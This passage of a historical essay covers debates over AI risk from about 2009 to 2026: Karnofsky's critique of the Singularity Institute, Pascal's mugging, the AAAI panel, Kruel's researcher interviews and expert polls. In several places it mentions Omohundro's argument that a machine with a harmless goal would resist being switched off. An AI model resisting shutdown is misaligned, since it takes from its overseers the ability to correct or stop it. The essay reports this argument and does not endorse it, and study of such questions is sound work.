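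Karnofsky tried again in the comments, using Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI as a test case. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, using programs that people may be unable to interpret, so nobody could just ask it what would happen in the world. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, but its designers had made it easy to understand. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple a comparison, and cited the winning entry in a million-dollar competition to predict what Netflix customers would like. That entry blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations would be considerably harder to explain.

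Neither reply conceded that tools made the institute's work pointless. Yudkowsky said that judging whether a tool was safe would require the same experts he wanted to recruit. He also rejected the charge that the institute had neglected tools, saying that Good, Vinge and the leading AI textbook had not proposed them as the obvious solution either. Muehlhauser accepted that a Friendly AI team might use tools in its research, but noted that a ban on agents would be fragile, because even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

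### A chain of assumptions

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario required many things to be true at once. Someone had to build an AGI fairly soon, it had to pursue a fixed goal, it had to become too powerful to stop, and theory written decades earlier had to apply to it. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He thought specialized programs might transform the world before AGI arrived, or programmers might find that making a machine intelligent and making it helpful were the same job, as they seemed to be for Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

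Muehlhauser replied with a shorter argument that did not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds. He added that the change could be abrupt even without self-improvement, because if computers were already powerful enough when someone worked out the software, one autonomous AI could become ten billion as fast as people could copy it.

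He agreed that the institute had caused some of the confusion. The shorter argument supports AI safety research in general, but it gives donors less reason to back one particular institute or a theory of self-modifying agents.

### Signs of weak competence

The rest of the critique was about the organization. Muehlhauser conceded more here than anywhere else:

| Karnofsky's criticism | Muehlhauser's reply |
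|---|---|
| The institute had written a great deal without clearly answering basic objections | Partly conceded: its arguments were often vague, and it lacked the people and money to write them all up |
| Few impressive people endorsed its views, and Thiel and Kurzweil seemed to disagree with them | Conceded: it had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
| It avoided tests of its ability, such as developing successful products | Partly conceded: tests were valuable, but products would distract from its mission |
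| It believed, without good evidence, that its people were unusually rational | Partly conceded: they were more rational than most, but had often overestimated themselves |
| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or theory | Rejected: it first had to attract enough donors and potential researchers |
| It had lost a large sum to theft in 2009 | Conceded: it had since won judgments for the full amount and tightened its controls |

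Karnofsky wrote that he had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but that they didn't prove their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball don't prove that their author can play. Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars would help a person more. This is a fair point about individuals, but the institute still had no good evidence for its high opinion of itself.

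Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organization. He thought withholding the money would also give the institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser believed reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had supporters, donors and experience with an unusually difficult cause.

### Pascal's mugging

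Many of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation.

Suppose that a $5,000 gift to a health charity saves one life, while the same gift to the institute has one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction. If extinction would mean the loss of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate, the expected gain from the gift to the institute is 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 10,000 lives. Even if a sceptic makes the chance a thousand times smaller, that gift still saves ten lives on average, so evidence about the institute's plans or staff hardly affects the comparison.

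Yudkowsky had named the flaw in this kind of reasoning himself. In his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people otherwise. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God. Treating bigger threats as less believable is the obvious defence, but it can fail because the number of victims can grow faster than the probability shrinks. In a notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, while 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. Suppose that a hypothesis becomes half as likely with each extra bit needed to describe it, and that the extra arrow takes ten bits. Raising the threat from 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑3 victims then makes it about a thousand times less likely, but multiplies the number of victims by vastly more than a thousand.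 In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Yudkowsky considered paying a fallacy. He said that people worried about extinction should not argue from tiny probabilities, partly because some ways to reduce the risk had a reasonable chance of working. He also thought that an argument that holds however low the probability falls makes people insensitive to evidence. In the 2011 interview, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they rejected such arguments too. Muehlhauser repeated in 2012 that they did not think the probability was tiny.

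When Karnofsky raised Pascal's mugging on GiveWell's blog in August 2010, the philosopher Nick Beckstead replied with a comparison to voting. A vote in an American swing state has about one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that would save an average of seven lives, not counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve this, though he could not prove it. Karnofsky answered that he objected to acting on a story with no serious evidence for it when he had no real sense of how unlikely it was. He did not object to small probabilities as such, and would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted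 the figure.

In August 2011 Karnofsky proposed a general remedy, moving rough estimates most of the way back towards what is normal. *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a philosopher's blog post, summarizes it with Karnofsky's example of two restaurants. One averages 4.75 stars over 200 reviews, and the other averages 5 stars over three. If a diner's general knowledge of restaurants is worth ten reviews averaging 3.5 stars, the adjusted scores are 4.69 and 3.85, so the first restaurant ranks well ahead. Likewise, a charity that claims an enormous benefit on almost no evidence should get little credit for it. The method works well for restaurants because none can score above five. It doesn't solve the problem of Yudkowsky's mugger unless people already have good reason to think that vast effects are extremely rare.

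Both sides rejected Pascal's Mugging, so their remaining disagreement was about probabilities. Tallinn estimated the probability of disaster at 10% or more, but a donor also needed to know how much the institute could reduce that probability.

### A smaller institute with a new name

Much of the reform was under way before Karnofsky's critique. Muehlhauser had improved the bookkeeping, and the institute had published a strategic plan and begun issuing monthly progress reports. Karnofsky welcomed these, though he found goals such as "publish more papers" too vague to measure. On 8 May 2012, three days before the critique, a progress report announced the Center for Applied Rationality as a separate organization. The previous year, Singularity University had approached the institute about buying the Summit.

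The critique led directly to the two long replies and a clearer public account of what the institute believed. Its influence on later changes is harder to establish. Karnofsky had complained that the staff did too little research, and six months later the institute held its first research workshop, on logic and probability. But Muehlhauser said the institute had always intended to move from recruiting people to research once it had enough money and talent, so the workshop may have been part of that plan rather than a response to Karnofsky.

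The institute sold the Summit in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Michael Anissimov, who had run its publicity, left that month. In 2000 the institute's whole mission had been to build a machine with smarter-than-human intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, the new mission was to ensure that such intelligence "has a positive impact". MIRI would put research, raising awareness and giving advice first, and would build the machine itself only "as necessary".

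Mathematics became MIRI's main work. When Karnofsky asked in October 2013 what each person was working on, Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled administration and organized workshops, and Paul Christiano was developing his results on probability and logic from the 2012 workshop, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013). The mathematical work partly met Karnofsky's demand for tests, because other mathematicians can check a theorem, though they can less easily check whether it will matter to a future AI.

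### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization that grew out of GiveWell. In 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained why he had come to see AI risk as an outstanding cause. Before 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments. His best guess was that those counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

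In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no definite reasons to reject those concerns. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, because it made much the same case as MIRI, more clearly. Instead it received much praise, and he found the criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

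Technical progress also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that people wrote most superhuman programs, and that programs rarely taught themselves from the rules alone. Since then, deep learning had produced powerful systems whose workings were hard to inspect, and reinforcement learning had made agents look easier to build than tools. Karnofsky still thought tools had some potential, but now thought they were more likely to prove impractical.

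His social circle had changed too. He shared a house with Beckstead, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, and he considered this a real but fairly minor influence. He did not withdraw his criticisms of the old institute's management, but said that MIRI had since dealt with some of them. Timelines Wiki records that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, which was more than the institute and MIRI together had spent from 2010 to 2013.

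## Why most AI researchers ignored the argument

Karnofsky eventually concluded that most AI researchers had ignored the Singularity Institute without having strong counterarguments. In 2008, however, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, asked some of its best-known members to formally consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and they thought it unlikely.

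### The AAAI panel

AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. The panel's terms of reference mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity and committed it to responding to fears about losing control, so its members knew the basic argument.

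The member list of AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures includes nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI, though it doesn't show whether anyone turned down an invitation. Wallach and Allen, who published the names on their machine ethics blog in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), were not on the list either, although their book on artificial moral agents came out that year. Almost all the members were AI researchers, so the panel seems to have left out people from outside the field in general.

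The AAAI panel had three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress and control, Milind Tambe the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After months of emails and calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, pointed out that the comparison was limited because the biologists had to deal urgently with a sudden advance and had paused some of their research, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing".

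The panel presented its conclusions in Pasadena on 15 July, at a session listed by IJCAI (2009), the field's main international conference. The chairs' interim report followed in August. The members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control, but they still valued research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" and a separate analysis of each form it might take. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists".

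The report doesn't give that rationale. It describes Kurzweil's hopes and the fears in popular films, but it doesn't discuss Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine with a harmless goal would resist being switched off. The members were also less united than the summary suggests. When a LessWrong reader asked McAllester whether anyone had yet shared the rationale, he answered that many people had supported the wording. He himself thought that an AI chain reaction within a few decades "should not be dismissed", and he added that he was trying his hardest to make one happen. Horvitz told a radio interviewer that he had mixed feelings.

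The subgroup on shorter-term challenges was more specific, recommending work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make computer viruses that learn about their targets and act in secret. The panel knew of no such attacks but wanted defences in advance. By November 2026, after several hacking incidents, Conitzer considered it undeniable that AI posed a significant risk to cybersecurity. The panel's sceptical members had identified a real danger, though they were thinking of human attackers.

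The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) appeared ten days after the Pasadena session, and its headline hardly matched the panel's lack of concern. LessWrong members overlooked the report at first, and the one who eventually posted it there could find nothing the panel had published to justify its position.

### A textbook, a handbook and an anthology

The argument reached AI students that December. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* lists six possible harms from AI, the last being the end of the human race. It summarizes Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. It concludes that AI systems need checks and balances, and goals that stay friendly through such changes. The account is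 fair, but it takes up only a few paragraphs in a book of more than a thousand pages.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) was a draft chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook on AI. It put the safety of machines approaching human intelligence between the ethics of near-term AI and the moral status of machines, two subjects that academics already discussed. Chalmers had published his paper on the singularity the year before.

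The fullest exchange in print was *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume of 20 chapters, many with short replies by other writers. At least four of the chapters were by the institute's staff or associates, according to the contents list on co-editor Eric Steinhart's page *The Singularity Hypothesis*. The editors reprinted the AAAI report in a part called "Skepticism". Itamar Arel, an AI researcher who replied to the report, thought it reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing the possibility of human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". In a milder reply, Vinge agreed with the panel about the value of software that helps people and machines work together, and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more and more people would join the effort anyway.

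Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI. He accepted its warnings about choosing the wrong goal and about trusting a system outside the conditions of its tests, but compared them to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but doesn't explain how to do it. He had first heard the chapter's story about the neural network and the tanks more than 25 years earlier, and the chapter cited nothing newer than 2004. Researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines, and Allen wanted to know which of them Yudkowsky thought were on the right track. He also argued that the danger depends on how AI is developed, since an AI that grew out of self-driving cars might fail differently from one that grew out of military robots.

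Allen's criticism is stronger than a general complaint about speculation because it is based on an engineer's need for a design. Even if Omohundro's general argument was right, an engineer couldn't use it to work out what to change in a particular program.

In March 2013 Marcus Hutter, Legg's former supervisor, wrote that the singularity had "finally" become an acceptable subject for investigation. His comment appears as an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Eden, Moor and colleagues edited. Hutter had worked on theories of general intelligence for years, so his relief is better evidence of how the subject had been received earlier than of any change of mind among his colleagues.

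### What researchers told Alexander Kruel

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, began emailing researchers to ask how they saw the risks from AI. In the template reproduced in *Interview series on risks from AI*, he explained that he was not a journalist or an academic and was conducting informal interviews for a community blog. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* lists 37 interviewees, most of whom seem to have found extinction through AI implausible. The sample is not representative of the field, since 10 of the 27 interviewees whose predictions were detailed enough for a later dataset were AGI researchers, a small minority in AI as a whole.

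In his second question, Kruel asked the researchers for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Pat Hayes, a pioneer of research on common-sense reasoning, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin said 0.1%, and Peter Gacs said about 1%. Michael Dyer thought people were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if the machines chose to keep some of them.

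Many AI researchers thought the problem was too far off. Peter Bentley wished researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog. David Plaisted was surprised that people were not more concerned, but he wasn't worried because AI seemed so difficult. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, William Uther called safety a worthwhile goal for a small number of researchers, but not an urgent one.

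Another common reason researchers gave was that they were building tools. Uther said they were working on "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation", and that an off switch would solve most problems like those in the *Terminator* films. Hayes compared a superintelligent machine to an unworldly scientist who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone. These replies counter the fear that machines will come to hate people, which Yudkowsky himself had rejected in 2001, but not Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on hatred.

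Several researchers objected to the demand that an AI be proved safe before it was built. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general AI, asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove an aeroplane safe before building one. He thought experience would shape an AI's behaviour as much as its initial design, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. J. Storrs Hall compared the demand to forbidding people to have a baby until someone could prove from its DNA that it would never sin.

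Some researchers also gave reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued that a mind can't improve itself quickly by introspection, because it has to try things in the world and see what works. He put the chance of a rise to vastly superhuman intelligence within days at essentially zero, and within five years at 1%. Uther asked why a laboratory of 50 researchers, which is presumably smarter than one person, had not designed a smarter laboratory and set off a "research lab singularity". Both arguments are serious and resemble points that Hanson and Chalmers's audience had raised. Karnofsky was therefore only partly right that researchers had no counterarguments, since they had some but had seldom worked them out in print.

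Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, did not dismiss the argument. He called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and recommended an article by Omohundro. He thought there was a 90% chance that a human-level AI could make itself vastly superhuman within five years, yet he put the risk of extinction this century at 0.01%. He wanted a little more work on safety immediately and much more as AGI came closer.

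Kruel's wording probably lowered some of the estimates. He defined "badly done" AI as a self-modifying AGI that is "not provably non-dangerous", which covers nearly any AGI anyone might build. LessWrong readers pointed out that researchers would not know what "provably friendly" meant, and Kruel replaced one such question with a plainer one about how important it was to study the risks.

Among those who declined, one said they were a roboticist "and not a futurist". Another would not express a firm opinion in public but said they might be "more forthcoming" in a bar, and a third thought the subject was best left to science-fiction writers.

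### The polls

Researchers who answered anonymous polls did not expect to wait centuries for human-level AI. FHI polled its own conference in January 2011, and in 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The dates are the median years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance:

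| People polled | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's conference, January 2011 | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviewees, 2011–12 | 20 | – | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
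| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The last two groups are the best guide to ordinary AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 FHI poll included only eight people who worked mainly in AI and robotics. The most-cited authors gave an average probability of 60% to a good outcome for humanity and 8% to an existential catastrophe. People at the AGI conferences put the probability of a catastrophe at 24%, so the researchers trying to build general AI were more worried than those who weren't.

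These figures come from few people, though they seem surprisingly close to the institute's views. Müller and Bostrom approached the 100 most-cited authors, and 29 replied. If half of those 29 gave 2050 or earlier for a 50% chance, they are only about 15 of the 100. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's coming book on superintelligence, which may have put off people who thought the subject silly. The medians also leave out those who answered "never", who made up 4% of all respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

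An earlier poll with less obvious sponsors had different results. It was taken in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI, where the audience included many prominent researchers. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The question set a higher standard than the later ones, so comparing the results doesn't show how much opinion changed.

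### Which explanations fit

The explanation with the most direct support is that researchers believed AGI was remote. The AAAI panel, most of Kruel's sceptics and the Dartmouth audience all expressed this belief in some form. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* quotes a later review, which found that the sceptics repeatedly said AI was nowhere near human level and had no obvious path there.

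The remoteness of AGI can't by itself explain the lack of interest. Hayes and Nilsson both named global warming as a greater worry, though its worst effects were also decades away. But climate scientists had measurements and a known cause to work on, while researchers who worried about AGI had nothing comparable to study, as Allen complained. The AAAI panel wanted to turn public attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The remoteness of AGI and the lack of a system to examine reinforced each other, so a researcher could think human-level AI fairly likely by 2050 and still see nothing useful to do about it in 2010.

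The field's focus on narrow tasks made researchers even less likely to engage with the argument. Müller and Bostrom describe general AI as a distant guiding idea for most researchers, who worked on specific problems. AGI researchers and leading AI researchers also disagreed about how human-level AI might be built. Among people at the AGI conferences, 46% thought whole brain emulation might contribute most, while none of the most-cited authors did. Arguments that relied on emulation, as Chalmers's did, therefore started from a technology that leading researchers did not favor.

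The AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed because AI had not delivered what its advocates promised, help explain why researchers said little in public. According to Conitzer, the winters gave the field a bad reputation for futuristic claims, and academics learned to emphasize rigorous results over predictions. A poll from just before the first winter supports this explanation. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 67 computer scientists in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine takeover called the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial. The next year, the Lighthill report for the British government attacked the field's lack of progress. Michie's respondents were willing to answer the question, while some of Kruel's would not discuss the subject under their own names. The samples are too different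 to measure a decline in willingness to discuss the risk, and caution about predictions does not justify thinking the risk is small.

There is also good evidence that the argument's associations put researchers off. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Horvitz had compared the ideas of some technologists to religious belief in the Rapture. Littman said that after every robot demonstration, however innocuous, someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and that the question ended all useful discussion. Müller and Bostrom avoided the words "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" in their questionnaire because these would link it to particular groups. In the Center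 on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, even a sympathizer recalls being embarrassed to mention the Singularity Institute because its first word set off "insanity alarms". These examples concern Kurzweil, films and a name, and none of them shows that researchers had met the institute's staff and disliked their manners.

The shortage of peer-reviewed papers is the weakest of the usual explanations. The AAAI panel did not complain about it, and the textbook, the handbook chapter and the academic anthology produced no visible change in the field. More papers in AI journals might still have helped a little, by leading researchers to respond to Omohundro's argument instead of the plot of *Terminator*.

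Opinion began to shift when AI systems improved. Selman saw a change among "a good fraction" of researchers by about 2014 and attributed it mainly to machine perception, which was finally starting to work after 50 years. He said the robot car that Thrun's team raced in 2005 had driven around "blind". Neural networks could now recognize images and speech using ideas from the mid-1980s, with vastly more data and computing power, which surprised many researchers who had abandoned those ideas. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, writes that before the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, planned a much longer inquiry to succeed the AAAI panel. Conitzer still found it absurdly forward when a stranger sat down beside him at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar and opened the conversation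 by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. In November 2026 he wrote that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers were confident would stay beyond AI for long. The month before, he had joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person assigned to the group refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list.
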